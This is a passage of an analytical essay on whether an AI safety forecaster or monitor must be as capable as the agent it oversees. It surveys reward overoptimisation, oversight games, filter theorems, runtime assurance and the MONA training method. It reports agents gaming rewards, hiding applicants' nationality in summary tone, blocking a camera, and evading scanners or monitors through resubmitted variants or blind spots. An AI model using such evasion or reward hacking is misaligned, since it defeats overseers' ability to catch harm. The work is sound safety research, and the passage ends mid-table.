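Even if a forecaster only vetoes plans and doesn't choose among them, a persistent agent needs to get past it only once. Suppose the forecaster misses 1% of harmful plans at random. If the agent submits 100 independent variants of a harmful plan, the chance that the forecaster blocks them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the agent has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 69 variants, that chance is about 50%.

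The 63% figure assumes that the forecaster's errors are independent. If its verdict depends only on the plan's central idea, rewording the plan doesn't change the verdict, and all 100 variants together have the same 1% chance as one. Kelly and colleagues found that errors tend to cluster, so the chance with a real forecaster is probably between 1% and 63%. It would be closer to 63% for an agent that tried 100 different ideas than for one that tried 100 wordings of the same idea.

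The overseer can also count failed attempts and distrust a plan that has already failed 40 times, whatever the forecast. Anthropic's check on its coding agent calls in a person after three blocks in a row. With a 1% miss rate, at least one of three independent tries would get through about 3% of the time. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports for its full check, that rises to about 43%. A limit on retries is therefore a good safeguard for a fairly accurate forecaster, but it can't make up for a poor one.

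### Chance, training and intent

How soon an agent reaches a blind spot in the forecaster depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose the blind spot covers one in 1,000 of the actions the agent might propose.

An agent that ignores the forecaster will propose such an action about once in 1,000 tries. Greater capability doesn't in itself raise this rate, though it may increase the damage each such action does.

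Training the agent on the forecasts, by contrast, shifts its proposals toward the forecaster's blind spot. Suppose that the forecaster overrates the actions there, that about one in 1,000 of the agent's proposals is such an action at first, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of proposing one by 1.5. After 17 rounds, about half of the proposals lie in the blind spot, and after 30 rounds more than 99% do. A blind spot 1,000 times smaller would delay this by only another 17 rounds. The shift can happen without the agent or its developers knowing that the blind spot exists. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant presumably learned to mislead its customers in this way.

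An agent that knows where the forecaster's blind spot is, and has a reason to exploit it, can do so on its first try, however small the blind spot is. The Go program that beat KataGo had gained similar knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses by playing against it.

The agent needs to know something about the forecaster only in this last case, and greater capability would presumably make that easier to learn. An overseer can therefore worry less about a capable agent that has never trained against the forecaster, can't test it and does not aim to evade it.

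### Training against a reward model

The best-known measurements of this drift come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the expense of human ratings, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. They did this either by having the language model write many answers and keeping the one the smaller model scored highest, or by reinforcement learning.

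The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the language model's original behaviour by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. When they kept the best of many answers, the true score followed the formula

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found this formula with up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to predict the results with up to 60,000.

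Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. So far, this supports the view that a more capable forecaster withstands more selection pressure.

Surprisingly, a larger agent exploited its judge no more than a smaller one did in an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They optimised two language models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against a reward model with 12 million, so the agents were 100 and 500 times the size of their judge. The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both agents, and the gap between the judge's score and the true score was also almost the same. The larger agent gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

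This result counts against the idea that exploitation must grow with the capability gap. But it rests on only two sizes of language model from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues say those models weren't capable enough to manipulate the judge on purpose. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can do this.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much the judge's training data matters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the judges had 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. The improvement in the true score was roughly proportional to

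√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This fitted the results very closely for every size of judge.

The formula implies that more data helps, but slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about a quarter. The formula also implies that once *K* exceeds roughly the logarithm of *M*, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm, because the judge provides no further information. A developer who can't improve the forecaster can therefore limit how hard the agent optimises against it.

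Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit that holds no matter how the developer uses the comparisons. Their proof assumes that learning the quality of one answer gives no information about the others. A forecaster that understands why some actions are harmful should be able to do better. But the result suggests that a forecaster can fail because it lacks evidence about what people want, and that no amount of general capability would make up for that.

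### More capable agents with a flawed score

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the score fixed and made the agents more capable. They built nine slightly wrong scores for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing a video game. They then varied the size of the agent's neural network and, in some tasks, its training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its information.

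In one task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim was to keep average journey times short, but the score rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and never merge, because the many cars already on the motorway could then go faster. Average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

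With five of the nine scores, more capable agents did worse by the true measure. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. An engineer testing the flawed traffic score on only the smaller agents would have found nothing wrong. With the other four scores, more capable agents did not do worse by the true measure. In the video game, for example, better agents flew more skilfully and scored well on both measures.

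Most of the flawed scores were strongly correlated with the true ones. High average accuracy gave little protection because the agents moved to the unusual situations where the flawed and true scores differed.

Pan's result may differ from Gao's because Pan's agents could change their behaviour more. Gao's language models stayed fairly close to their original behaviour, and the larger one started from better answers. Pan's agents learned from scratch, and a larger network could discover a strategy that a smaller one couldn't represent or execute. If this is right, a gap in capability matters most when the agent can find new strategies, and those are the agents people would most want a forecaster for. Both experiments are old, though, and neither involved an agent that understood how its judge worked.

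Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which this pattern ends in disaster. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed outcome score that contains only limited information about what people want. They prove that the result will be catastrophic unless the designer supplies a vast amount of information in advance. An agent that acts at random is safe under the same conditions because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe.

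Their example is a power grid, where a coding agent is scored on keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both changes once it noticed them, but it couldn't list every such change beforehand.

A forecaster's designer could avoid some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem treats outcomes, or clusters of similar outcomes, as unrelated, so knowing that one is bad gives no information about the others. It also assumes that the designer fixes the score before the agent learns about the world, whereas an overseer can keep correcting a forecaster. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent under the right restraints can do better than no agent, even with a poor score.

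### Oversight games between unequal players

Few researchers have directly measured how well oversight works as the capability gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini. They rated each model separately in the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. They also took a general rating for each model from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better.

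In this rating system, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten times as often as the weaker. Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's. The estimates allow for a chain of helpers, in which the Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every step.

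| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

The much higher figure for Debate should be compared with the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. On these estimates, oversight across such a gap mostly fails, and it fails more often as the gap widens.

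The ratings show a more complicated pattern than the last column. In Wargames, the more capable Houdinis escaped about as often as the less capable ones. The low success rate there has more to do with the Guard's weakness than with the Houdini's extra ability, and a better Guard would do better against any Houdini. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a working program that contained the fault, but they were no better at hiding it.

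Engels and colleagues expect differences in general ability not to matter below the level a model needs to play a game at all, or above the level at which it plays perfectly. They confirmed this with a simple counting game, in which extra ability brought no benefit once a model had found the winning strategy. If forecasting the harm of some class of actions has a similar ceiling, a forecaster that has reached it can safely oversee any agent on those actions.

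The games are simple, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive instead of training them to. We can therefore learn little about a current forecaster from the exact percentages, but the differences between the games suggest that no single safe gap applies to every kind of action.

### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A filter is a separate program that reads a language model's input or output and blocks anything harmful. Their main theorem is about input filters.

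It relies on a tool from cryptography called a time-lock puzzle. The sender can seal a message quickly, but anyone else must do a set amount of computing to read it, and extra processors don't shorten the wait. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist, though nobody has proved it. A model with enough time can open the message, but a filter that runs for much less time can't.

The theorem also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it may have learned from the model's answers but has no access to its internals, and that there are many possible innocent requests, which the filter has to let through. Ball and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, for any such source of innocent requests there is some model and some source of harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from the innocent ones. If the model and the person making the request share a secret,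 the result holds for every practical filter, even one much more powerful than the model.

The theorem means that nobody can build a fast filter that is certain to protect every model whose workings it can't access. It doesn't show that a fast filter will fail on a particular model, because Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to defeat filters. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency Ethereum in which thieves used a supposedly theoretical flaw to take more than $60 million.

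The main theorem doesn't apply to a forecaster of effects, because such a forecaster reads the agent's proposed action instead of the request that prompted it. Even if a hidden message made the agent propose a blackout, the forecaster could still read the proposal.

A second theorem, closer to the forecaster's case, covers filters that read the model's output and decide whether it is harmful. Ball and colleagues define harm by an "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and they suggest thinking of it as nature's verdict on what the output leads to. They prove that for any model there is a similar model, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the original model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

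Formally, the second theorem does apply to forecasts. But its proof requires the environment to compute the solution to a puzzle too hard for any efficient filter, and the amount of harm depends on that solution. Transformers and power lines don't perform this kind of computation. An action might come closer to it if it starts other software or depends on people who know things the forecaster doesn't. For most actions on a grid, harm is hard to predict for more ordinary reasons, which the theorem doesn't cover.

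The second theorem is also poor support for the claim that the forecaster must match the agent, because if it applied, a forecaster that matched or exceeded the agent would still fail. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model and that developers need access to its internal workings.

Ball and colleagues also object to Bengio's Scientist AI, whose proposers accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it guards. They ask why a company that had a trustworthy AI that intelligent would use the untrusted one. The objection is fair if the forecaster has to judge how good every action is, but weaker if it only has to veto harmful ones.

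### Do smarter agents serve their principals worse?

Economists have long studied what happens when a person, the principal, delegates work to an agent who knows more. They call what the agent gains from the principal's ignorance an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that this research gives little support to predictions of AI disaster, because the rents it finds are usually modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who has to hire people to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by hiring smarter people, and he suspects the child would do better. Anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why.

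Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature and consulted several economists who work on it. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out blind spots. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told them that it would be easy to write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realising that the agent can reach it in a harmful way. He thought the conclusion would follow so directly that economists may have seen little point in studying it.

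Hanson is right that economists haven't shown that smarter agents serve their principals worse. But economists have hardly studied the case in dispute, so the lack of such a finding is weak evidence either way. Carlier and Davidson add that many of the results depend on details of the model, and that nearly all assume someone can enforce the contract.

Some of the economic findings do carry over. Agents gain more when their tasks are complex and hard to monitor, which is a problem for anyone relying on a weak forecaster. Competition helps the principal, who can choose from equally able agents the one that is easiest to keep honest. Hanson's young monarch probably benefits from this, since the child can ask one clever adviser about another and count on courts and rivals to restrain them both. A weak forecaster would need comparable help from other capable AI systems that are willing to give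 it.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the same theory to teams of AI agents that report to a supervising agent. They point out that unequal information becomes a problem only when the agents have goals of their own, since agents whose incentives match the supervisor's will report truthfully.

### Penalties that grow as detection falls

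If a forecaster seldom catches harmful actions, the overseer could compensate by punishing the agent more severely when the forecaster does catch one. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for human criminals in 1789. Saunders adapts the idea to AI in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*.

Suppose a harmful action earns the agent a gain *g* if the overseer misses it, and the overseer detects it with probability *p*. An agent that is caught loses the gain and receives a penalty *P*. Harm stops being worthwhile when *pP* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*, so the penalty has to exceed *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the overseer detects only 2% of harmful actions, the penalty has to exceed 49 times the gain.

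Saunders applies this to the informed oversight problem. The overseer checks the AI's essay for copying against a few books picked at random from a large library. The overseer will usually miss the copying, but a large enough penalty makes copying not worth the risk. The overseer can be much less capable than the AI, as long as it has some chance of finding the right book and can recognise the copying when it does.

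False accusations limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose an honest action also earns *g*, and the overseer wrongly punishes 5% of honest actions. With a penalty of 49*g*, an honest action loses the agent about 1.5*g* on average, so the agent will learn to do nothing. To deter harm without also deterring honest work of the same value, the overseer has to punish honest actions at a lower rate than it detects harmful ones, which few forecasters would manage when they detect only 2% of harmful actions.

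Saunders identifies another problem, which arises when the agent isn't sure whether an action is forbidden. An agent that can't rule out copying something by accident will avoid writing about Shakespeare, because the overseer could easily find a similar passage among the many books on him. It will write about an obscure blog post instead, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. More generally, the penalty is meant to make up for a weak overseer, but it pushes the agent towards actions whose faults, if any, the overseer would struggle to find.

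The scheme fails altogether if the agent can predict what the forecaster will miss. A 2% detection rate might mean that every harmful action has a 2% chance of being caught. Or the forecaster might always catch one kind of harmful action, which makes up 2% of the total, and miss all the others. An agent that knows which kind to avoid will never be penalized, so a penalty of 49 times the gain, or any larger one, won't deter it from the others.

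The overseer can restore some uncertainty by sending randomly chosen actions to engineers for a full investigation, so that the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. This works only if the engineers can find the harm. If the harm won't appear for ten years and the engineers can't foresee it either, the chance of detection is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter the agent.

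## Asking narrower questions, or limiting what the agent plans for

Neither a penalty nor a veto can prevent harm that nobody foresees. But engineers often keep a machine safe without predicting everything its controller will cause. They let a complex controller do almost anything, as long as a simple backup could still take over and prevent an accident. A forecaster that checked only whether a backup could still do this might stop harmful plans even if it could never work out their full consequences.

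### A car that can always stop

Many such designs follow the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a high-performance primary controller that engineers may not have fully verified, a backup controller that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that watches for imminent violations and switches to the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives one rule for switching. The monitor calculates every state the system could reach if the primary controller acted for one more short interval and the backup controlled it from then on. If any of those states is unacceptable, the backup controls the system during that interval instead.

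The same rule could decide whether to approve an agent's action. Call the acceptable states the safe set, and call anything the controllers don't choose, such as wind or a wet road, a disturbance. The monitor approves action *u* in state *x* only if

F(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in R for every *w* in W

Here W contains every disturbance the engineers assume is possible, and F gives the next state. R contains the states from which the backup can keep the system in the safe set from then on, whatever disturbances in W occur.

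Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 m/s, and the backup controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 400/10 = 40 m. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, a car holding its speed travels 2 m before the next check, so it needs 42 m of clear road. A car accelerating at 3 m/s² would travel slightly further before the next check and be moving slightly faster by then, so it would need a little over 43 m. With 42.5 m clear, the monitor lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate at that rate.

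The monitor needs no skill at choosing routes, however good the AI is at crossing a crowded city. It needs only the car's speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and a lower limit on how hard the car can brake. It doesn't have to predict what the AI will do next, because the backup can take over at the next check. Since the rule covers every possible action, selection pressure can't lead the AI to an unsafe action that the monitor would miss, as long as the assumed limits are right. With 42.5 m clear, for example, the monitor would refuse a proposal to accelerate at 3 m/s², however often the AI made it and whatever its reason.

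### Finding a backup plan

A formula gives the states from which the backup can recover for a car, but engineers may not be able to list those states in advance for more complicated machines. A predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan as the system runs. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter looks for a plan that ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a car at rest. If it finds one, the filter allows the action and keeps the plan; otherwise, the system follows the last plan the filter kept. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that some filters adjust an unsafe action as little as possible instead of rejecting it.

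Even a complex, untrusted system can supply the backup plan if a much simpler system checks it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that uses checks while the system runs instead of advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, yet the aircraft provably never collide.

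*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a similar check, called a shield, that stops an agent from breaking rules written in formal logic while it is still learning. The shield depends on the agent's inputs and outputs, the rules and a simplified model of the surroundings, but not on how the agent learns. It improved learning in most of the experiments. Its main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

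A small error can make such a model fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that a filter can fail when its assumptions are slightly off, and they add a recovery mechanism for that case. Suppose the car's brakes slow it at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. If the monitor orders a stop 40 m from a wall, the car hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s, nearly a third of its original speed.

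The engineers can assume worse brakes, but the car then needs more room.

| Weakest braking the monitor allows for | Clear road needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m |
| 3 m/s² | 67 m |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m |

A car that drives only when it has 200 m of clear road ahead will be very safe but nearly useless in a city. The monitor can be much less capable than the driver, but if it knows too little about the brakes, it will still approve unsafe actions or reject safe ones.

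### The grid agent's delay in March

This approach could have helped with the grid agent's plan to postpone maintenance on three transformers from March to October. The agent foresaw that a line closure would leave a city dependent on those transformers in August, but the forecaster did not.

Suppose a repair crew needs two weeks for each of the three transformers and the hot weather starts on 1 July. The engineers know that neglected transformers may fail in the heat, and they tell the monitor to assume that any one line may be closed at any time. The monitor checks each closure and finds one that would leave the city with only these three transformers, so it requires the repairs to be finished by 1 July. The repairs take six weeks, so the backup plan of sending in the crew works if the crew starts by 20 May. The monitor can let the agent postpone the work until then, after which the operators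 take over. If postponing meant releasing the crew until October, the monitor would refuse in March, because the crew would not be back in time.

The monitor runs through a fixed list of line closures, which takes much less skill than predicting which of them will happen. It also doesn't need to work out the purpose behind the agent's plan. It does have to consider the summer, which a forecaster that looks only one month ahead can't do.

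The monitor also has to judge the grid as a whole. If the operators notice the danger four weeks before July, they still have time to repair any two of the transformers, but not all three. A forecaster that checked only whether each delay could be undone on its own would approve all three delays.

### Can people undo it?

Reversibility is an attractive question for a weak forecaster because it seems to need so little foresight. If an action turns out badly, people can restore the old state. But they first have to notice, and harm may build up in the meantime. If an action does harm at a rate of at most *h*, people notice within time *n* and they need time *t* to undo it, the total harm is at most

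*h*(*n* + *t*)

Suppose a new way of buying reserve power could waste at most £5,000 an hour, the daily accounts would reveal the waste within 24 hours, and restoring the old method takes an hour. The company can then lose at most £125,000 over those 25 hours. The forecaster needs only upper limits on these three quantities, which may be much easier to find than the action's actual effects.

The formula doesn't help if any of the three has no useful limit. An overheated transformer may go unnoticed for years, and a blackout may do its damage before anyone can act.

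Another narrow question is whether an action makes harm more likely than doing nothing would. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives a limit on this increase as an example of a safety requirement. The answer depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts in August, when the neglected transformers are about to fail, cutting power to half the city does less harm than doing nothing, so the action passes. To catch the harm caused by postponing the repairs, the overseer would have to compare the power cut with what would have happened if the agent had never postponed them.

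A developer might instead forbid dangerous types of action, such as permanently deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible where people understand the agent's environment well, but point out that an agent in the real world can usually achieve the same result in many ways. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with zeros or lose the password that unlocks it.

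### Can people stay in control?

A forecaster could ask more broadly whether, after this action, people will still be able to notice and correct problems. This question covers many kinds of harm that nobody has listed, because people who keep this ability can deal with surprises.

Some parts of the question are easy. An action clearly reduces control if it turns off the control room's alarms, deletes the records of switching or locks out the operators. A forecaster can recognise such actions without knowing why the agent wants to take them.

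Other parts are about as hard to predict as anything else. Suppose the grid agent offers to run the night shift. The operators are still allowed to take over at any moment, but after two years without practice, they may not be able to run the grid by hand. They may also trust the agent so much that they would never try. To predict this, the forecaster has to know how skills fade, how managers cut staff and how people respond to a system that is nearly always right.

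The company could replace part of that forecast with a test by having the operators run the grid without the agent one night a month to see whether they still can. This seems more reliable than a forecast by either system, although success on a quiet night in May is weak evidence that the operators could handle an emergency in August.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a capable system optimises against it. For example, an agent trained to leave its off switch working might learn to make everyone so dependent on its services that nobody dares to use the switch. The switch would still work, so asking only whether it works would not reveal the problem.

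### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want advanced AI to have the kind of guarantee that engineers provide. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof doesn't require understanding how the AI works internally. It may show that a harmful outcome is impossible, or only that its probability stays below some limit.

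Today's AI testing has been compared to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade.

The verifier needs little ability of its own. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check a finished one, so a powerful AI that nobody trusts could do the search. If no proof can be found for a safe action, the verifier will reject it, so the verifier's weakness leads to false rejections instead of false approvals.

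Most of the difficulty lies in the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of the world may be simpler than a skilled policy for acting in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays well. This only partly supports the hope that a weaker forecaster would be enough. The rules determine what position a move produces, but working out whether that position is lost can take as much skill as playing.

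People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them, without predicting which will occur. This applies the braking rule to human conduct, with the same trade-off. The verifier must reject nearly every message if the set includes an operator whom a clever message could persuade to do anything, but if that operator is left out, the proof doesn't cover persuasion.

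### Does the model match the world?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model is accurate enough. Andrew Dickson, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes a related point about the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. He says the formal guarantee covered only whether the lander's software would run as designed, not the landing itself.

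One of the original proposal's co-authors replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can also check the model against observations and switch to a backup when the two disagree. This works well when errors show up early. A driver will probably notice weak brakes in ordinary stops before needing to make an emergency one. But a power grid model that leaves out how traders react to shortages may fit every observation until the first serious shortage.

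Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough for a good model to exist. This seems right, but the good model may exist only inside the agent. If only a system as capable as the agent could build or check such a model, equal capability is still needed, but at an earlier stage. Developers do have more time, since they can spend years on a model and reuse it for many agents, while a forecaster that starts afresh may have seconds for each action.

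A proof of safety also guarantees less as a plan gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A plan that is safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, the number of actions the grid agent proposes in a month. They therefore suggest approving an agent for a limited period and moving to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again before the period ends.

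In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews the research on world models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because mistakes can also enter through what a system observes, how it evaluates a prediction and how it carries out a decision.

### What researchers have built since 2024

The largest test of the idea was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that a "gatekeeper" AI could control real systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the planned uses.

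The programme has since moved away from that goal. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explains that ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the needed abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Some of the earlier work continues, including mathematical models of how medicines reach patients, but nobody has yet shown a gatekeeper controlling a national grid.

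ARIA gave other reasons for the change of plan, so it isn't evidence that the method fails on physical systems. But the clearest progress has come in software, where the environment follows exact rules. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs about the program that stands between an AI agent and the systems it acts on. The proofs assume the agent could output anything and show that the program would still enforce its safety rules, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. For example, such a program could ensure that no payment above £1,000 leaves an account, but not that smaller payments do no harm.

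*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete proof is still not feasible in realistic cases for machines with learned parts, and recommends Simplex as protection while the system runs.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A developer can also leave the forecaster unchanged and limit what the agent learns to plan for. The training method MONA is designed to do this by replacing real long-term results with an overseer's expectations.

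In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest total of

immediate reward + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer can consider effects years ahead when approving an action, but training doesn't reinforce the action for what later follows from it. This matters for what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The first step usually earns little by itself. Ordinary training reinforces it because it makes later reward possible, while MONA reinforces it only if the overseer can see a good reason for it.

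In one example, an agent earns money by sending malicious software, while a simple scanner checks its outgoing code. Ordinary training against the scanner may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the overseer doesn't need to have thought of this trick, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer and so earns no extra approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests.

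In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up data in which nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced an agent that hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh applicant's debts very low, but warned about the thin margin of an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. In one run the team accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid the information. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

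The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for one point each. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in. The agent can score twice by pushing one box in front of the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the original team's published data.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
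|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent did the task less reliably. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without hacking, and it was sometimes longer than one step. They also prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. The overseer's foresight still limits what the agent can learn, but the agent can become better than the overseer at the task.

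Heath then replaced the ideal approval with small learned models that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that a poor forecaster keeps the agent safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat. Heath acknowledges these limits. Most of the settings were also run only once.

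### When a better forecaster makes things worse

With MONA, a more accurate forecaster can be less safe. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent uses a prediction market to forecast how much reward each summary will lead to. Skilled traders may notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without learning why it works, and the agent learns to cheat.

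Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar failure when they let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries. The update *MONA three month later* says that the person giving approval must not simply rate the outcome predicted by a highly accurate simulator or a prediction market. The approval should reflect paths to success that a trusted person can understand.

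If a forecaster reports only how well the measured result will turn out, making it as capable as the agent is not enough here and may do harm, because it can reward a trick that a weaker forecaster would miss. It would also have to report how the agent achieves the result.

This protection covers only plans that need several steps. If the overseer overrates a single action, MONA trains the agent to take it, just as ordinary training would. The programming agent could still, in a single step, write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to make its proposals look better than they are. MONA removes only the incentive this training would otherwise create, so an agent that acquired long-term aims in some other way may still pursue them.

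The developer therefore has to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm. Buying reserve power one day at a time is safer in this respect than approving a plan for the whole year. Farquhar and colleagues admit that for a vastly superhuman agent the safe size may be very small, and nobody knows how small. One switching command on a grid can black out a city, so the overseer would still have to judge each command correctly.

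## Letting the forecaster report that it does not know

A forecaster that can't judge a switching command could report this, and the overseer could then refuse the command or pass it to an engineer. This would weaken the fourth premise of the argument that the forecaster must match the agent, namely that a weaker forecaster can't catch certain harmful plans and can't tell that it is missing anything. If it could tell, the agent's extra foresight would lead to delays and false rejections instead of disasters.

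### What abstention costs

The forecaster in the grid example approves 941 actions a month, one of which is harmful. Suppose it starts abstaining on a tenth of the harmless actions it used to approve, or 94 a month. The company's gain depends on how likely the forecaster is to abstain on the harmful action too.

| Chance of abstaining on the missed harmful action | Harmful actions let through each month | Extra harmless actions held up |
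|---|---|---|
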